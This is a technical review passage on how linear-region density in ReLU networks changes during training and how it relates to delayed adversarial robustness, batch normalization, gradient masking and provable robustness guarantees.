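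Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam at several training steps to compute every region boundary in a square that passes through three MNIST training images. During the second descent, a dense band of region boundaries formed along the decision boundary, while large regions formed around the three images.

They also counted regions at step 95,381 in a network whose initial weights they had enlarged eightfold. Two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of equal area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. On average, the slices near the decision boundary had 3.2 times as many regions. The number of lines separating the regions may differ by less, because $n$ lines that all cross one another produce about $n^2/2$ regions. In that case, 3.2 times the regions would require only about 1.8 times the lines.

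These counts all come from one step of one run, so they can't show whether the boundaries had moved to where they were at that step. The evidence of movement is the sequence of pictures, in which the partition switched periodically between configurations. The concentration near the decision boundary rose and fell, as did adversarial accuracy.

The density around random points probably fell partly because the total boundary area in the domain shrank, so "migration" describes only part of the change. For a zone with one ten-thousandth of the volume to hold half of all the boundary area, its density would have to be about 10,000 times that of its surroundings. The counts differ far less than that between slices, although each slice covers a wide area, so the density right at the decision boundary may be much higher than the counts suggest.

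Most of the concentration comes from the deeper layers. Humayun and colleagues separated the partition by layer in a perceptron of depth 6 and width 200, and found that neurons in deeper layers contributed more to the band along the decision boundary. They explain on their project page that deeper neurons can be more localized. A first-layer boundary is flat and runs across the entire input space, so it can follow a curved decision boundary only for a short distance. Later boundaries can bend to run alongside the decision boundary and avoid the data.

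A 12-layer language model showed a similar pattern. At step 197, near the peak of the ascent, LC was very high close to three random training points in a slice of the model's input space. By step 372,759, LC was concentrated away from those points, especially in the deeper layers. Because this model uses GeLU activations, the picture shows crossing counts rather than an exact partition.

A slice through three MNIST images exaggerates distances. Suppose a boundary lies at distance $d$ from an image, and the part of its unit normal $n$ that lies within the plane is $n_P$. Within the plane, the distance to the boundary is

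$$\frac{d}{\|n_P\|}.$$

For a random plane in 784 dimensions, $\|n_P\|$ is typically about $\sqrt{2/784}\approx 0.05$, so the boundary looks about 20 times as far away as it is. A plane through training images isn't random, and this factor may be smaller if the network's neurons respond mainly to differences between such images. Even so, a region that looks wide in the slice may be thin in other directions.

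This distortion affects early and late pictures alike, so it does not explain the change between them. The crossing count, which probes random directions across all 784 dimensions, independently supports the fall in density around the images. The evidence for the gathering near the decision boundary comes only from the pictures. One could test for this gathering directly by repeatedly halving the segment between two images of different classes to find points on the decision boundary. If the gathering is real, the crossing count at those points should rise during the second descent.

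### What brings the late phase forward or delays it

Humayun and colleagues varied the network and its training to see what changes the timing of region migration:

| Change | Network and data | Region migration |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 | perceptron, MNIST | earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 | perceptron, MNIST | earlier |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Correctly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | perceptron, MNIST | earlier |
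| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | perceptron, MNIST | later |

Training on more images made the late phase start earlier when the labels were correct and later when they were random. Random labels contain no pattern that a network could use, so it has to memorize each image separately. The ascent then lasted longer and the second descent began later. The timing therefore seems to depend on how much the network has to memorize, not on the amount of data itself. Random labels had less effect on LC around random points, which suggests that the extra boundaries separated individual images.

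Humayun and colleagues inferred that regions migrate earlier with larger batches from an earlier rise in adversarial accuracy. They suggest that larger batches help by making the gradient less noisy. But at any given step, a network trained with batches of 512 has also processed eight times as many examples as one trained with batches of 64, so comparing them by training step doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

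The LC peak around training images rose as network width increased from 20 to 1,000, but it was lower at 2,000 than at 1,000. Humayun and colleagues consider this a possible sign of implicit regularization, a tendency of very large networks to learn simpler functions without an explicit penalty on complexity.

The main text and the appendix give conflicting accounts of how depth affects the LC peak. The main text reports that the peak grows with depth in fully connected MNIST networks. The appendix reports a less sharp peak in deeper MNIST networks, and describes the higher peaks of deeper convolutional networks as contrary to the MNIST result. The initial weights may explain the difference, because the main text lists its networks among those with enlarged weights, while the appendix networks have an ordinary first descent. Both parts of the paper report that the late phase is more pronounced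 or comes earlier in deeper networks.

Humayun and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They left plain stochastic gradient descent for future work, so their results don't show that region migration occurs with every common optimizer.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization had the largest effect of any change they tried. During training, it takes the weighted sums $z$ that one neuron receives for a batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns:

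$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

The neuron switches where $\hat z=0$, which means at

$$z=\mu-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\sigma.$$

At the start of training, batch normalization's scale γ is 1 and its shift β is 0, so the boundary passes through the batch mean. Among all boundaries with the same orientation, this one has the smallest total squared distance to the examples, because the mean minimizes the sum of squared deviations. Humayun and colleagues use this argument, from a 2022 proof by Balestriero and Baraniuk, to explain why batch normalization keeps region boundaries close to the data.

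For example, suppose a neuron's weighted sums for three examples are 8, 9 and 13. Without batch normalization and with a bias of zero, the neuron switches at 0, and all three examples lie on the same side. With batch normalization it switches at the mean, 10, which separates the third example from the others. The standard deviation is 2.16, so with a scale of γ = 1, a learned shift of β = 1 moves the boundary to 7.84, just below the lowest example. Training can still move a boundary away from the batch, but only by making β large compared with γ.

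The argument does not show that boundaries crowd around individual images, because the average of a batch can lie in an empty area between clusters. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and 1, the average is 0, which is also the decision boundary. A boundary at 0 has the smallest total squared distance to the two points, but no other position between them is farther from the nearest point. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether batch normalization raises LC around individual images.

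Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization after every convolution in a network trained on CIFAR-10, and local complexity (LC) became higher overall. The first descent disappeared, LC rose steadily, and the second descent was weaker than without batch normalization. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization trained on the full ImageNet dataset, LC kept rising, with no sign of a second descent. The paper's main text says that batch normalization removes the first descent, but its appendix says that it removes the second.

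Humayun and colleagues left batch normalization out of their main experiments, though they note that modern high-performing networks almost universally use it. Their curves therefore describe image classifiers without batch normalization, which limits how widely the three phases apply.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, measured the effect with exact counts. They trained networks on three artificial datasets with two inputs and 200 examples each, and counted all regions in a square window centred on the average of the data. After 100 passes through the data, the mean counts included:

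| Dataset | Hidden layers | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Quantiles | 1 layer of 128 | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two Moons | 1 layer of 128 | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random Uniform | 1 layer of 128 | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Gaussian Quantiles | 3 layers of 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two Moons | 3 layers of 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random Uniform | 5 layers of 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 |

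In the networks with one hidden layer, most of the extra regions come from lines crossing inside the window. A layer of 128 neurons has only 128 boundary lines, so additional lines entering the window can add at most 128 regions. The difference in the first row is 4,314 regions, so at least 97% of it must come from crossings. Batch normalization makes crossings likely because it keeps the lines near one central point.

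Counting regions exactly was not feasible for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so Qi and colleagues measured the share of neurons whose boundary cut through a box around the average input to the neuron's layer. In all three hidden layers, this share was at least as high with batch normalization as without it for every box with a radius of at least 0.01. They have no proof that batch normalization must increase the number of regions in trained networks, because that would require a theory of how β and γ change during training.

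Their results support the claim that batch normalization places more boundaries in the part of the space that contains the data. They are weaker evidence about the second descent. With 200 examples and batches of 64, 100 passes are about 400 steps, which is early in training compared with the MNIST experiments. The windows are also centred on the average of the data, whereas Humayun and colleagues placed much smaller probes at individual images.

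After training, one can absorb batch normalization into the network's weights and biases without changing its function. A network with batch normalization can therefore still represent a migrated partition, but the normalization changes which partitions training is likely to produce.

### Other measurements of regions during training

In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick had already tracked linear regions during training in fully connected networks on MNIST. They counted the regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. At initialization, the count was close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but never moved far from its starting value. Consistent with this, the distance to the nearest region boundary grew quickly at first and then shrank more slowly. Regions therefore expanded and then contracted, which matches the first descent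 and the ascent in region density.

Hanin and Rolnick suggested that the network first learns simple patterns, which allows regions to grow, and later shrinks the regions to fit individual examples. They described this as speculation, but it is consistent with the longer ascent that Humayun and colleagues later found with random labels. However, Hanin and Rolnick obtained similar distances around random points, training images and test images, whereas the ascent in the small MNIST networks of 2024 was much sharper around training images. This may be because those networks were trained on only 1,000 images.

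In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick saw no second descent and concluded that the size of the region boundaries stays roughly constant throughout training. But they stopped training after 20 passes through the data, when test accuracy was between 95% and 98%. The second descent in the four-layer network from 2024 began after 2,000 passes, so their runs were probably too short to show one.

Much longer runs appear in Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*. They gave random labels to random points in a square and trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons. The mean numbers of regions in the whole square were:

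| Passes through the data | 200 points | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,151 | 1,153 | 1,152 |
| 30 | 919 | 891 | 392 |
| 100 | 1,219 | 1,288 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 1,784 | 2,233 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 1,950 | 2,774 | 68 |
| 50,000 | 2,436 | 3,152 | 41 |

With 200 or 1,000 points, the count fell and then rose, as in the first descent and the ascent. There was no lasting late fall, even though 50,000 passes through 200 points take more than 300,000 steps at a batch size of 32. Long training therefore need not reduce the total number of regions. Region migration could still have occurred, because a count over the whole square can't detect boundaries that move from the data to the decision boundary. Random labels may also have delayed any late phase beyond the end of the runs.

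With 10,000 points, the count collapsed within 100 passes, and the network failed to form a useful decision boundary. A low region density can therefore mean that a network has failed to learn its training data, so a fall in LC is little evidence of the quality of the learned function unless the network still classifies that data correctly. The size of the drop also depended on the optimizer. With 5,000 points, the count after 10,000 passes was 452 with Adam but 962 with stochastic gradient descent, only 16% below its initial value.

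In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) placed more region boundaries near the data by adding a loss term that penalizes large pre-activations. This works because a neuron whose pre-activation is close to zero at a data point is often close to switching there. The penalty was strongest early in training and then faded. On small two-dimensional datasets, it increased the number of regions, which was counted exactly, and improved test accuracy during most of training. On ImageNet, four standard networks had higher accuracy in the early epochs and about the same or slightly higher final accuracy. Having more region boundaries near the data early in training thus appears compatible with good generalization.

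The ImageNet result is weaker evidence about regions because a network can also reduce the penalty by rescaling its weights without moving any region boundaries. Wei and colleagues did not count regions on ImageNet, so smaller pre-activations alone could have produced the early gains there.

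## Delayed robustness and how far it has been replicated

Several experiments support delayed robustness in small networks trained on MNIST, but the evidence for larger image classifiers is weaker. Humayun and colleagues tested these classifiers mainly with a short PGD attack. Later tests with AutoAttack allowed each pixel to change by less than one brightness level, and one convolutional network lost robustness as training continued.

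### The 2024 experiments

Humayun and colleagues used adversarial examples to test whether a network whose test accuracy has settled might still improve on other inputs. After each training update, they used PGD to generate new adversarial examples from the test set against the current weights, and recorded the network's robust accuracy. This is a harder test than a fixed set of adversarial examples, which may stop working merely because the weights have changed.

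In their main experiments, the networks had ordinary initial weights and no batch normalization. Robust accuracy rose late in six settings:

| Network | Data | When robust accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 4 layers, 200 neurons wide | 1,000 MNIST images | from about step 10,000 of 100,000 |
| CNN, 5 convolutional and 2 linear layers | CIFAR-10 | late in training |
| CNN of the same design | CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes | late in training |
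| ResNet18, 16 filters wide | CIFAR-10 | from about step 10,000 |
| ResNet18, standard design | Imagenette | late in training |
| Language model, 12 layers | Shakespeare, character by character | during the second descent in LC |

Robust accuracy also rose late in two models that generalized late, an MNIST perceptron with its initial weights enlarged eightfold and a transformer trained on modular addition. In the perceptron, robust accuracy peaked periodically instead of rising steadily, so measuring it at a single step could be misleading.

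The paper reports robust accuracy only as curves. Its most specific claim is that the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 had almost the same robust accuracy as test accuracy after 200,000 steps. The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial versions of its training images. On CIFAR-10, at the common perturbation size of 8/255, networks trained this way are usually still much less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. If ordinary training closed that gap at a similar perturbation size, it would outperform the standard defense, so the details of the attack matter.

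Humayun and colleagues used perturbation sizes (ε) of 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. They ran PGD with a step size of 0.0156, taking 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the smallest ε is close to 8/255, or 0.031. Even the largest is mild for MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues made 0.3 the usual choice.

Ten steps are too few for the larger perturbations. They move a pixel by at most

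$$10\times 0.0156=0.156,$$

so an attack that starts at the original image never uses its full allowance at ε = 0.16 or 0.20. A random starting point doesn't solve this, because about half the pixels then start on the wrong side of their original value and have further to go. At ε = 0.03 the search is coarse instead, since a single step covers half the allowance. The curves for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette may therefore overstate robustness even if the gradients are healthy. On MNIST, 100 steps are enough to cross the whole permitted range several times.

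Humayun and colleagues do not mention repeating their runs with different random seeds. Their LC plots include 99% confidence intervals, but these presumably describe variation between inputs within one run, since LC is an average over inputs. A late rise in so many different settings is unlikely to be an accident of one initialization, but repeated runs would be needed to show how much its timing and size vary between seeds.

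Changes that made region migration happen earlier, such as a wider network or more correctly labelled data, also made robustness rise earlier. Widening the ResNet18 from 16 to 64 filters and doubling the language model's layers from 6 to 12 had the same effect. In the MNIST perceptron, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed the rise in robust accuracy, although weight decay usually hastens delayed generalization. In a CNN on CIFAR-10, moderate changes in weight decay could either hasten or delay region migration.

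### Attacks on a language model's embeddings

Text consists of discrete characters, so an attacker can't change it by an arbitrarily small amount. Humayun and colleagues instead attacked the language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the characters inside the network, changing each coordinate by up to 0.03. The altered vectors generally don't correspond to any text, so the experiment measures how sensitive the network is to small changes in its embeddings, not how well it resists an attacker who can only change the text.

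A fixed ε is also harder to interpret for embeddings than for images. The brightness scale of an image is fixed, but a language model's embeddings are learned and can grow during training. If the typical size of a coordinate grows from 0.1 to 0.2, an ε of 0.03 allows a change of 30% early in training but only 15% later. Robust accuracy could then rise even if the network remained equally sensitive to relative changes. Scaling ε with the size of the embeddings at each checkpoint would rule out this explanation.

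### Replications on MNIST and synthetic data

Patel and Montúfar trained a perceptron of the same depth and width on 1,000 MNIST images. They set its initial weights to twice the size given by He initialization, a common rule for choosing them. Late in training, their smoothed measure of linear-region density fell and the network's accuracy on adversarial examples rose.

Enlarged initial weights are also the usual way to induce grokking on MNIST, so this run alone could not show that delayed robustness occurs under ordinary conditions. In an appendix, Patel and Montúfar repeated the experiment at the standard scale and at three times that scale. Adversarial accuracy rose late in both cases, as the smoothed density fell, so delayed robustness on MNIST doesn't depend on enlarged weights. Its relation to the network's gradient may, however, because the average size of the gradient at the data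 followed the smoothed density closely only when the initial weights were large.

Patel and Montúfar ran a version of the standard-scale experiment eight times, but they report the spread of a quantity from one of their theoretical bounds, not of robust accuracy. They also trained perceptrons on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and found some evidence of the same late changes. They describe these results as limited, because perceptrons classify such images poorly and the smoothed density takes a lot of computation for inputs with so many dimensions.

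A synthetic task shows a similar sequence in a case where the useful part of the input is known. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, gave a two-layer network inputs with 40,000 coordinates. The first two coordinates were each 1 or −1, and their product was the correct label. The other 39,998 were noise, each 0.05 or −0.05. The noise was small in each coordinate but large in total:

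$$0.05\times\sqrt{39{,}998}\approx 10,$$

compared with a length of only $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.4$ for the two useful coordinates. With 400 training examples, the network could easily recognize each one by its noise.

The network first memorized the examples and later generalized, which required it to use the first two coordinates. It became robust to additional random noise in the other 39,998 coordinates only after it had generalized. A network can thus learn to use the right part of the input before it stops responding to the rest. This experiment supports a delay between generalization and robustness, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attack because it rarely points in the most harmful direction, which an attacker searches for.

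### Tests with AutoAttack

Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a wider range of networks. These included a perceptron with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and a ResNet18 without batch normalization. They also tested two vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The language models they tested were Pythia, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training, and a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare.

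In the smaller networks that the researchers trained themselves, AutoAttack accuracy began to rise long after training and test accuracy had levelled off, and the crossing count fell at the same time. The transformers used layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each example instead of across a batch. Layer normalization did not prevent delayed robustness, whereas batch normalization did.

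The perturbations were very small:

| Network | Data | ε | Change per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual perceptron | MNIST | 0.03 | 7.7 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| ViT Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| ViT Small | Imagenette | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| GPT | Shakespeare | 0.01 | (embeddings) |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile, a large text collection | 0.001 | (embeddings) |

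The last column assumes that brightness runs from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so the attacks on the ResNet18 and the two ViTs changed each pixel by less than the difference between neighboring levels. The usual value for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about 12.5 times the one used in these attacks. The value for MNIST is a tenth of the usual 0.3, and the value for the GPT model is a third of the one in the 2024 experiment.

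Fahradyan and colleagues also ran a shorter search than AutoAttack's standard one. They gave each gradient-based attack 10 steps instead of 100, with five restarts, and gave Square Attack 2,000 queries instead of 5,000. A restart tries a new starting point, but it doesn't replace the later steps, in which the attack shortens its step size and refines a promising change. The standard version might therefore find adversarial examples that this shorter search missed.

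Even so, some of the networks were far from robust. In a separate experiment, which compared intact networks with altered ones, Fahradyan and colleagues measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack, whether or not they were correct. The intact networks had these values:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 71.88% | 39.84% |
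| GPT | 63.48% | 59.38% |
| Pythia 160M | 41.21% | 6.64% |

Robust accuracy can't be higher than the share of unchanged predictions, because a prediction that stays correct also stays the same. If the attack used the same ε as in the training curves, the ViT's robust accuracy was at most 40% against changes of less than one brightness level. The sample was also probably small, since both of the ViT's percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128. A sample of that size would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

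Pythia 160M reached at most 7% robust accuracy, compared with 41% accuracy without an attack. Its robustness may have risen during training, but it was still very low at the end, even at ε = 0.001. The small GPT model did much better at a larger ε, but the two ε values are not directly comparable because the models' embeddings may differ in size.

The delay was also less clear in Pythia. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, LC fell and robust accuracy rose relatively early in training. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the very large training set explains this, since Humayun and colleagues had found that more data makes delayed robustness appear earlier. This is plausible, but the early timing means that the Pythia results mainly show robustness and LC changing together, and are weak evidence that robustness arrives long after ordinary performance has settled.

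### Could gradient masking explain the rise?

Gradient masking by large logits is a serious concern for the 2024 CIFAR-10 results, because those networks were trained with cross-entropy and had no weight decay to limit their logits.

If PGD also uses cross-entropy and computes with the usual 32-bit numbers, large logit gaps would make it fail in two stages. Once the correct class's logit exceeds all the others by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1. The gradient term that would lower the correct logit then disappears, leaving only the terms that raise the wrong ones. Once the gap reaches roughly 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero as well, and PGD has no gradient to follow. The published robustness curves don't show how large the logits became, so PGD could have failed in this way.

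Masking of this kind is less likely on MNIST. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, the 2024 setup used squared error for perceptrons and cross-entropy for the other networks. Squared error trains the correct output towards a fixed target such as 1 and the other outputs towards 0, so it penalizes outputs that grow beyond the target. If an attacker applies cross-entropy to ten outputs with these values, the correct class has a probability of only

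$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+9e^0}\approx 0.23,$$

which leaves a usable gradient.

The appendix of the 2024 paper contains an AutoAttack figure in which robustness rises during delayed generalization, although Fahradyan and colleagues say that the study used only PGD. They present their own AutoAttack results as evidence against gradient masking. Humayun and colleagues take the appendix figure as a sign that delayed robustness is universal, which is too broad a claim for a figure whose caption gives no dataset, network or perturbation size. The caption also refers to delayed generalization, so the figure may not concern the networks in which test accuracy had settled long before robustness rose.

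AutoAttack addresses the objection about large logits because one of its losses doesn't depend on their scale and one of its attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradients. If accuracy still rises late under AutoAttack, growing logits are unlikely to be the reason. But Fahradyan and colleagues left out Square Attack for the language models, so every attack on those models relied on gradients.

The answer also applies only at the perturbation sizes tested. In the one-input network from the introduction, PGD started from the input −0.1 wrongly counts it as robust at ε = 0.7. At ε = 0.5 the input is robust, because an attacker can reach at most 0.4 and the positive class begins at 0.5. AutoAttack would correctly confirm robustness at ε = 0.5, but that would not make the PGD result at ε = 0.7 more reliable.

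The CIFAR-10 evidence has the same gap. A ResNet18 could become truly robust at ε = 0.0025 while its apparent robustness at 0.03 or more came from gradient masking. Patel and Montúfar note that small gradients near the data make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find adversarial examples. That difficulty could also reflect either real robustness or masking. Running the standard AutoAttack at 8/255 on checkpoints of the 2024 ResNet18, with several random seeds, would test the original claim directly. On MNIST, the late rise in robustness under AutoAttack at ε = 0.03 already makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation at that perturbation size.

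### A network that became less robust

Walker and colleagues trained a CNN with six convolutional layers, two linear layers and no biases on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. They used squared error and a weight decay of 0.001, and trained for 36,000 steps (9,000 epochs). The network's robustness, measured as accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, declined late in training. When they replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, the same network became more robust.

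Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk co-wrote both papers, and Walker and colleagues describe delayed robustness as an established extension of grokking. They attribute the decline to the network's Jacobian, which weight decay alone did not bring into the form their theory associates with robustness.

Several differences from the 2024 experiments could also have contributed, including the number of images. Delayed robustness appears earlier with more training data, so a network trained on only 1,024 images might have needed more than 36,000 steps. But the MNIST perceptron was trained on a similar number of images and began to improve near step 10,000, so a small training set does not always cause such a long delay.

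The missing biases may matter more. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number, so no pre-activation changes sign. Each linear region is therefore a cone from the origin. Training can turn the boundaries but can't shift them away from the origin, so they have less freedom to move away from the data. Walker and colleagues left out the biases because their theory assumes that the constant term of each affine function is zero.

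The attack was also different. The perturbation was 4/255, or 0.016, about half the smallest one in the 2024 experiments but six times as large as the one Fahradyan and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose under a short PGD attack at 0.03 and fell under AutoAttack at 0.016, which is the pattern gradient masking would produce. But the two results come from different networks with different losses, so the comparison doesn't show that masking occurred. Applying both attacks to the same checkpoints would separate the effect of the attack from that of the network.

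Whatever the cause, long training does not reliably make a network robust, even without batch normalization. Humayun and colleagues identified batch normalization as the main exception to delayed robustness, but the description of this CNN does not mention it.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had already reported, in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They found this *robust overfitting* on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and showed that stopping near the peak avoids much of the decline.

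Delayed robustness and robust overfitting can both occur because the gain and the decline start from very different levels of robustness. An ordinarily trained network has little robustness to lose at first and plenty of room to improve. An adversarially trained network acquires robustness early and can then lose some of it. If the first network rose from 0% to 20% robust accuracy and the second fell from 50% to 45%, the second would still be more robust.

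Adversarial training requires the correct class throughout a box around each training image, whereas ordinary training requires it only at the image itself. The stricter requirement is much harder to satisfy and gives the network more to memorize, so the late gains on training images may come from details that don't carry over to new images. The extra memorization might also delay region migration, as random labels did in the 2024 experiments. Tracking the crossing count during adversarial training would test this conjecture.

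Architecture may also contribute. The ResNets in studies of adversarial training normally include batch normalization, which prevented or greatly delayed the rise in robustness in the 2024 experiments. Humayun and colleagues conclude that longer training may make networks more robust. For adversarially trained networks, the findings on robust overfitting instead support stopping early.

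## Whether fewer regions near the data make a network robust

Having few linear regions around an image does not by itself make a network robust there. Humayun and colleagues attribute delayed robustness to the network becoming linear around its training points, which leaves each point inside a large region. But the network is robust within that region only if its output changes slowly there relative to the correct class's lead. The region would also have to be as wide as the attack, and the crossing count covers a far smaller neighborhood.

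### The argument from region size

The argument runs as follows:

1. Low LC at an input $x$ means that $x$ lies inside a large linear region.
2. Within that region, the network is affine.
3. It is easy to calculate how much an affine function can change when an attacker changes each input by at most ε.
4. The network is therefore robust at $x$.

Having fewer regions near the data does not guarantee robustness. A ReLU network is by definition affine within a region, so the possible change in its output there is easy to calculate, but that change may be large enough to alter the predicted class.

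A linear classifier is the clearest counterexample. It computes $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and predicts the class from the sign of $f(x)$. It has no hidden neurons, so the whole input space is one region and LC is zero everywhere, whatever the radius of the probe. An attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that pushes $f(x)$ towards zero, which changes the output by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The output reaches zero when

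$$\varepsilon=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and $f(x)=0.5$. Then $\|w\|_1=30.72$, and an ε of about 0.016, or roughly four brightness levels out of 255, is enough to bring the output to zero. Random changes of the same size typically shift the output by $0.016\times0.01\times\sqrt{3072}\approx0.009$, less than 2% of the 0.5 the attacker needs.

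Robustness thus depends on the slope relative to the *margin*, which is $|f(x)|$ here. A small slope alone does not make a network robust, because dividing $w$ and $b$ by 100 makes the slope 100 times smaller without changing any adversarial example.

A network can also be robust with many regions near the data. If the output zigzags between 0.99 and 1.01 all around a data point, local complexity (LC) there is high, but no small perturbation can bring the output to zero.

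In the two-neuron network from the discussion of region migration, LC at the training points −1 and 1 falls from 1 to 0 as the parameter $w$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but the network becomes no more robust. The decision boundary stays at 0, so an attacker still has to move either point a distance of 1 to reach it.

PGD can still become less successful. At ε = 1.5, an attacker can move the input from −1 to 0.5, so an adversarial example exists. PGD with one random start finds it only if the start lands on the slope or already beyond the decision boundary. The chance of this is 47% when $w=0.9$ and 20% when $w=0.1$. Region migration would therefore raise the measured robustness from 53% to 80%, although the true robustness is zero in both cases. In a larger network the gradient is rarely exactly zero, and PGD follows its sign however small it is, so this effect would normally be weaker.

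### What a linear region can guarantee

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, worked out how much protection a known region gives. Their result uses two distances. For an attacker who may change every input by up to ε, these are

$$d_B(x)=\min_j\frac{|a_j(x)|}{\|\nabla a_j(x)\|_1},\qquad d_D(x)=\min_{s\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_s(x)\|_1}.$$

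Here $a_j$ is the pre-activation of neuron $j$, $f_c$ is the score of the predicted class and $f_s$ is the score of another class. The quantity $d_B$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest region boundary, as in Hanin and Rolnick, but in the norm used to measure the attack. The quantity $d_D$ is the distance from $x$ to where the decision boundary would be if the affine function around $x$ applied to the whole input space.

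No adversarial example can be closer to the input than the smaller of the two distances. If $d_D$ is smaller, it is the exact size of the smallest successful perturbation, because the affine function is still valid at that point. If $d_B$ is smaller, it is only a lower bound on that size, because the network may behave differently beyond the region boundary.

The one-input network with region boundaries at 0, 1 and 2 and decision boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 illustrates both cases:

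| Input | $d_B$ | $d_D$ | Guaranteed radius | True distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Enlarging a region improves the guarantee only until $d_B$ reaches $d_D$. In the linear classifier $d_B$ is infinite, but the guarantee stops at 0.016.

Croce and colleagues found that the regions of normally trained networks are too small to give useful guarantees, so they added a training penalty that pushes both region boundaries and the decision boundary away from each training point. The penalty improved the robustness they could prove on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. On some datasets, they could compute the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction for as many as 99% of the test points.

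This is good evidence that one can train for large regions and robustness together. It doesn't isolate the effect of region size, because the penalty also increases the distance to the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues explain that they need the region term because existing proof methods work well only when most neurons stay on or off under small changes to the input. Moving the decision boundary away was not enough on its own to prove good bounds. Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks in practice, yet these methods can often prove almost nothing about their robustness. Large regions may therefore matter more for proving that a network is robust than for making it robust.

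### Whether linearity causes adversarial examples or prevents them

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. In a linear function with thousands of inputs, many tiny changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output, as in the classifier above. Qin, Martens and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), where training networks to behave linearly around the data made them more robust. Humayun and colleagues cite this work when they describe large linear regions as a precursor of robustness.

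The two views are compatible. Qin and colleagues define γ as the largest error that one can make within the permitted box by predicting the loss $\ell$ from its gradient at $x$:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\right|.$$

They then prove that, for every permitted δ,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

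The gradient term can be as large as $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$, which is the danger that Goodfellow and his co-authors described. Linearity removes only γ, so Qin and colleagues propose a training penalty that contains both γ and the gradient term.

They also report that penalizing γ alone can be sufficient, although adding the gradient term works better on some datasets, especially ImageNet. This seems to conflict with the linear classifier, but Qin and colleagues make the *loss* linear, not just the network. Cross-entropy is never negative. If the loss is already close to zero at $x$ and nearly linear throughout the box, it can't have a steep gradient, because it would then fall below zero on one side. In symbols,

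$$\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1\le\ell(x)+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

A linear network can have a very nonlinear loss. Multiplying the weights and output of the linear classifier by 20 gives $f(x)=10$. With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-f(x)})$, or about 0.00005. An attack with ε = 0.033 changes $f(x)$ to about −10 and raises the loss to about 10, whereas linear extrapolation from the gradient at $x$ gives a loss of only 0.001. So γ is about 10, even though the classifier has a single linear region.

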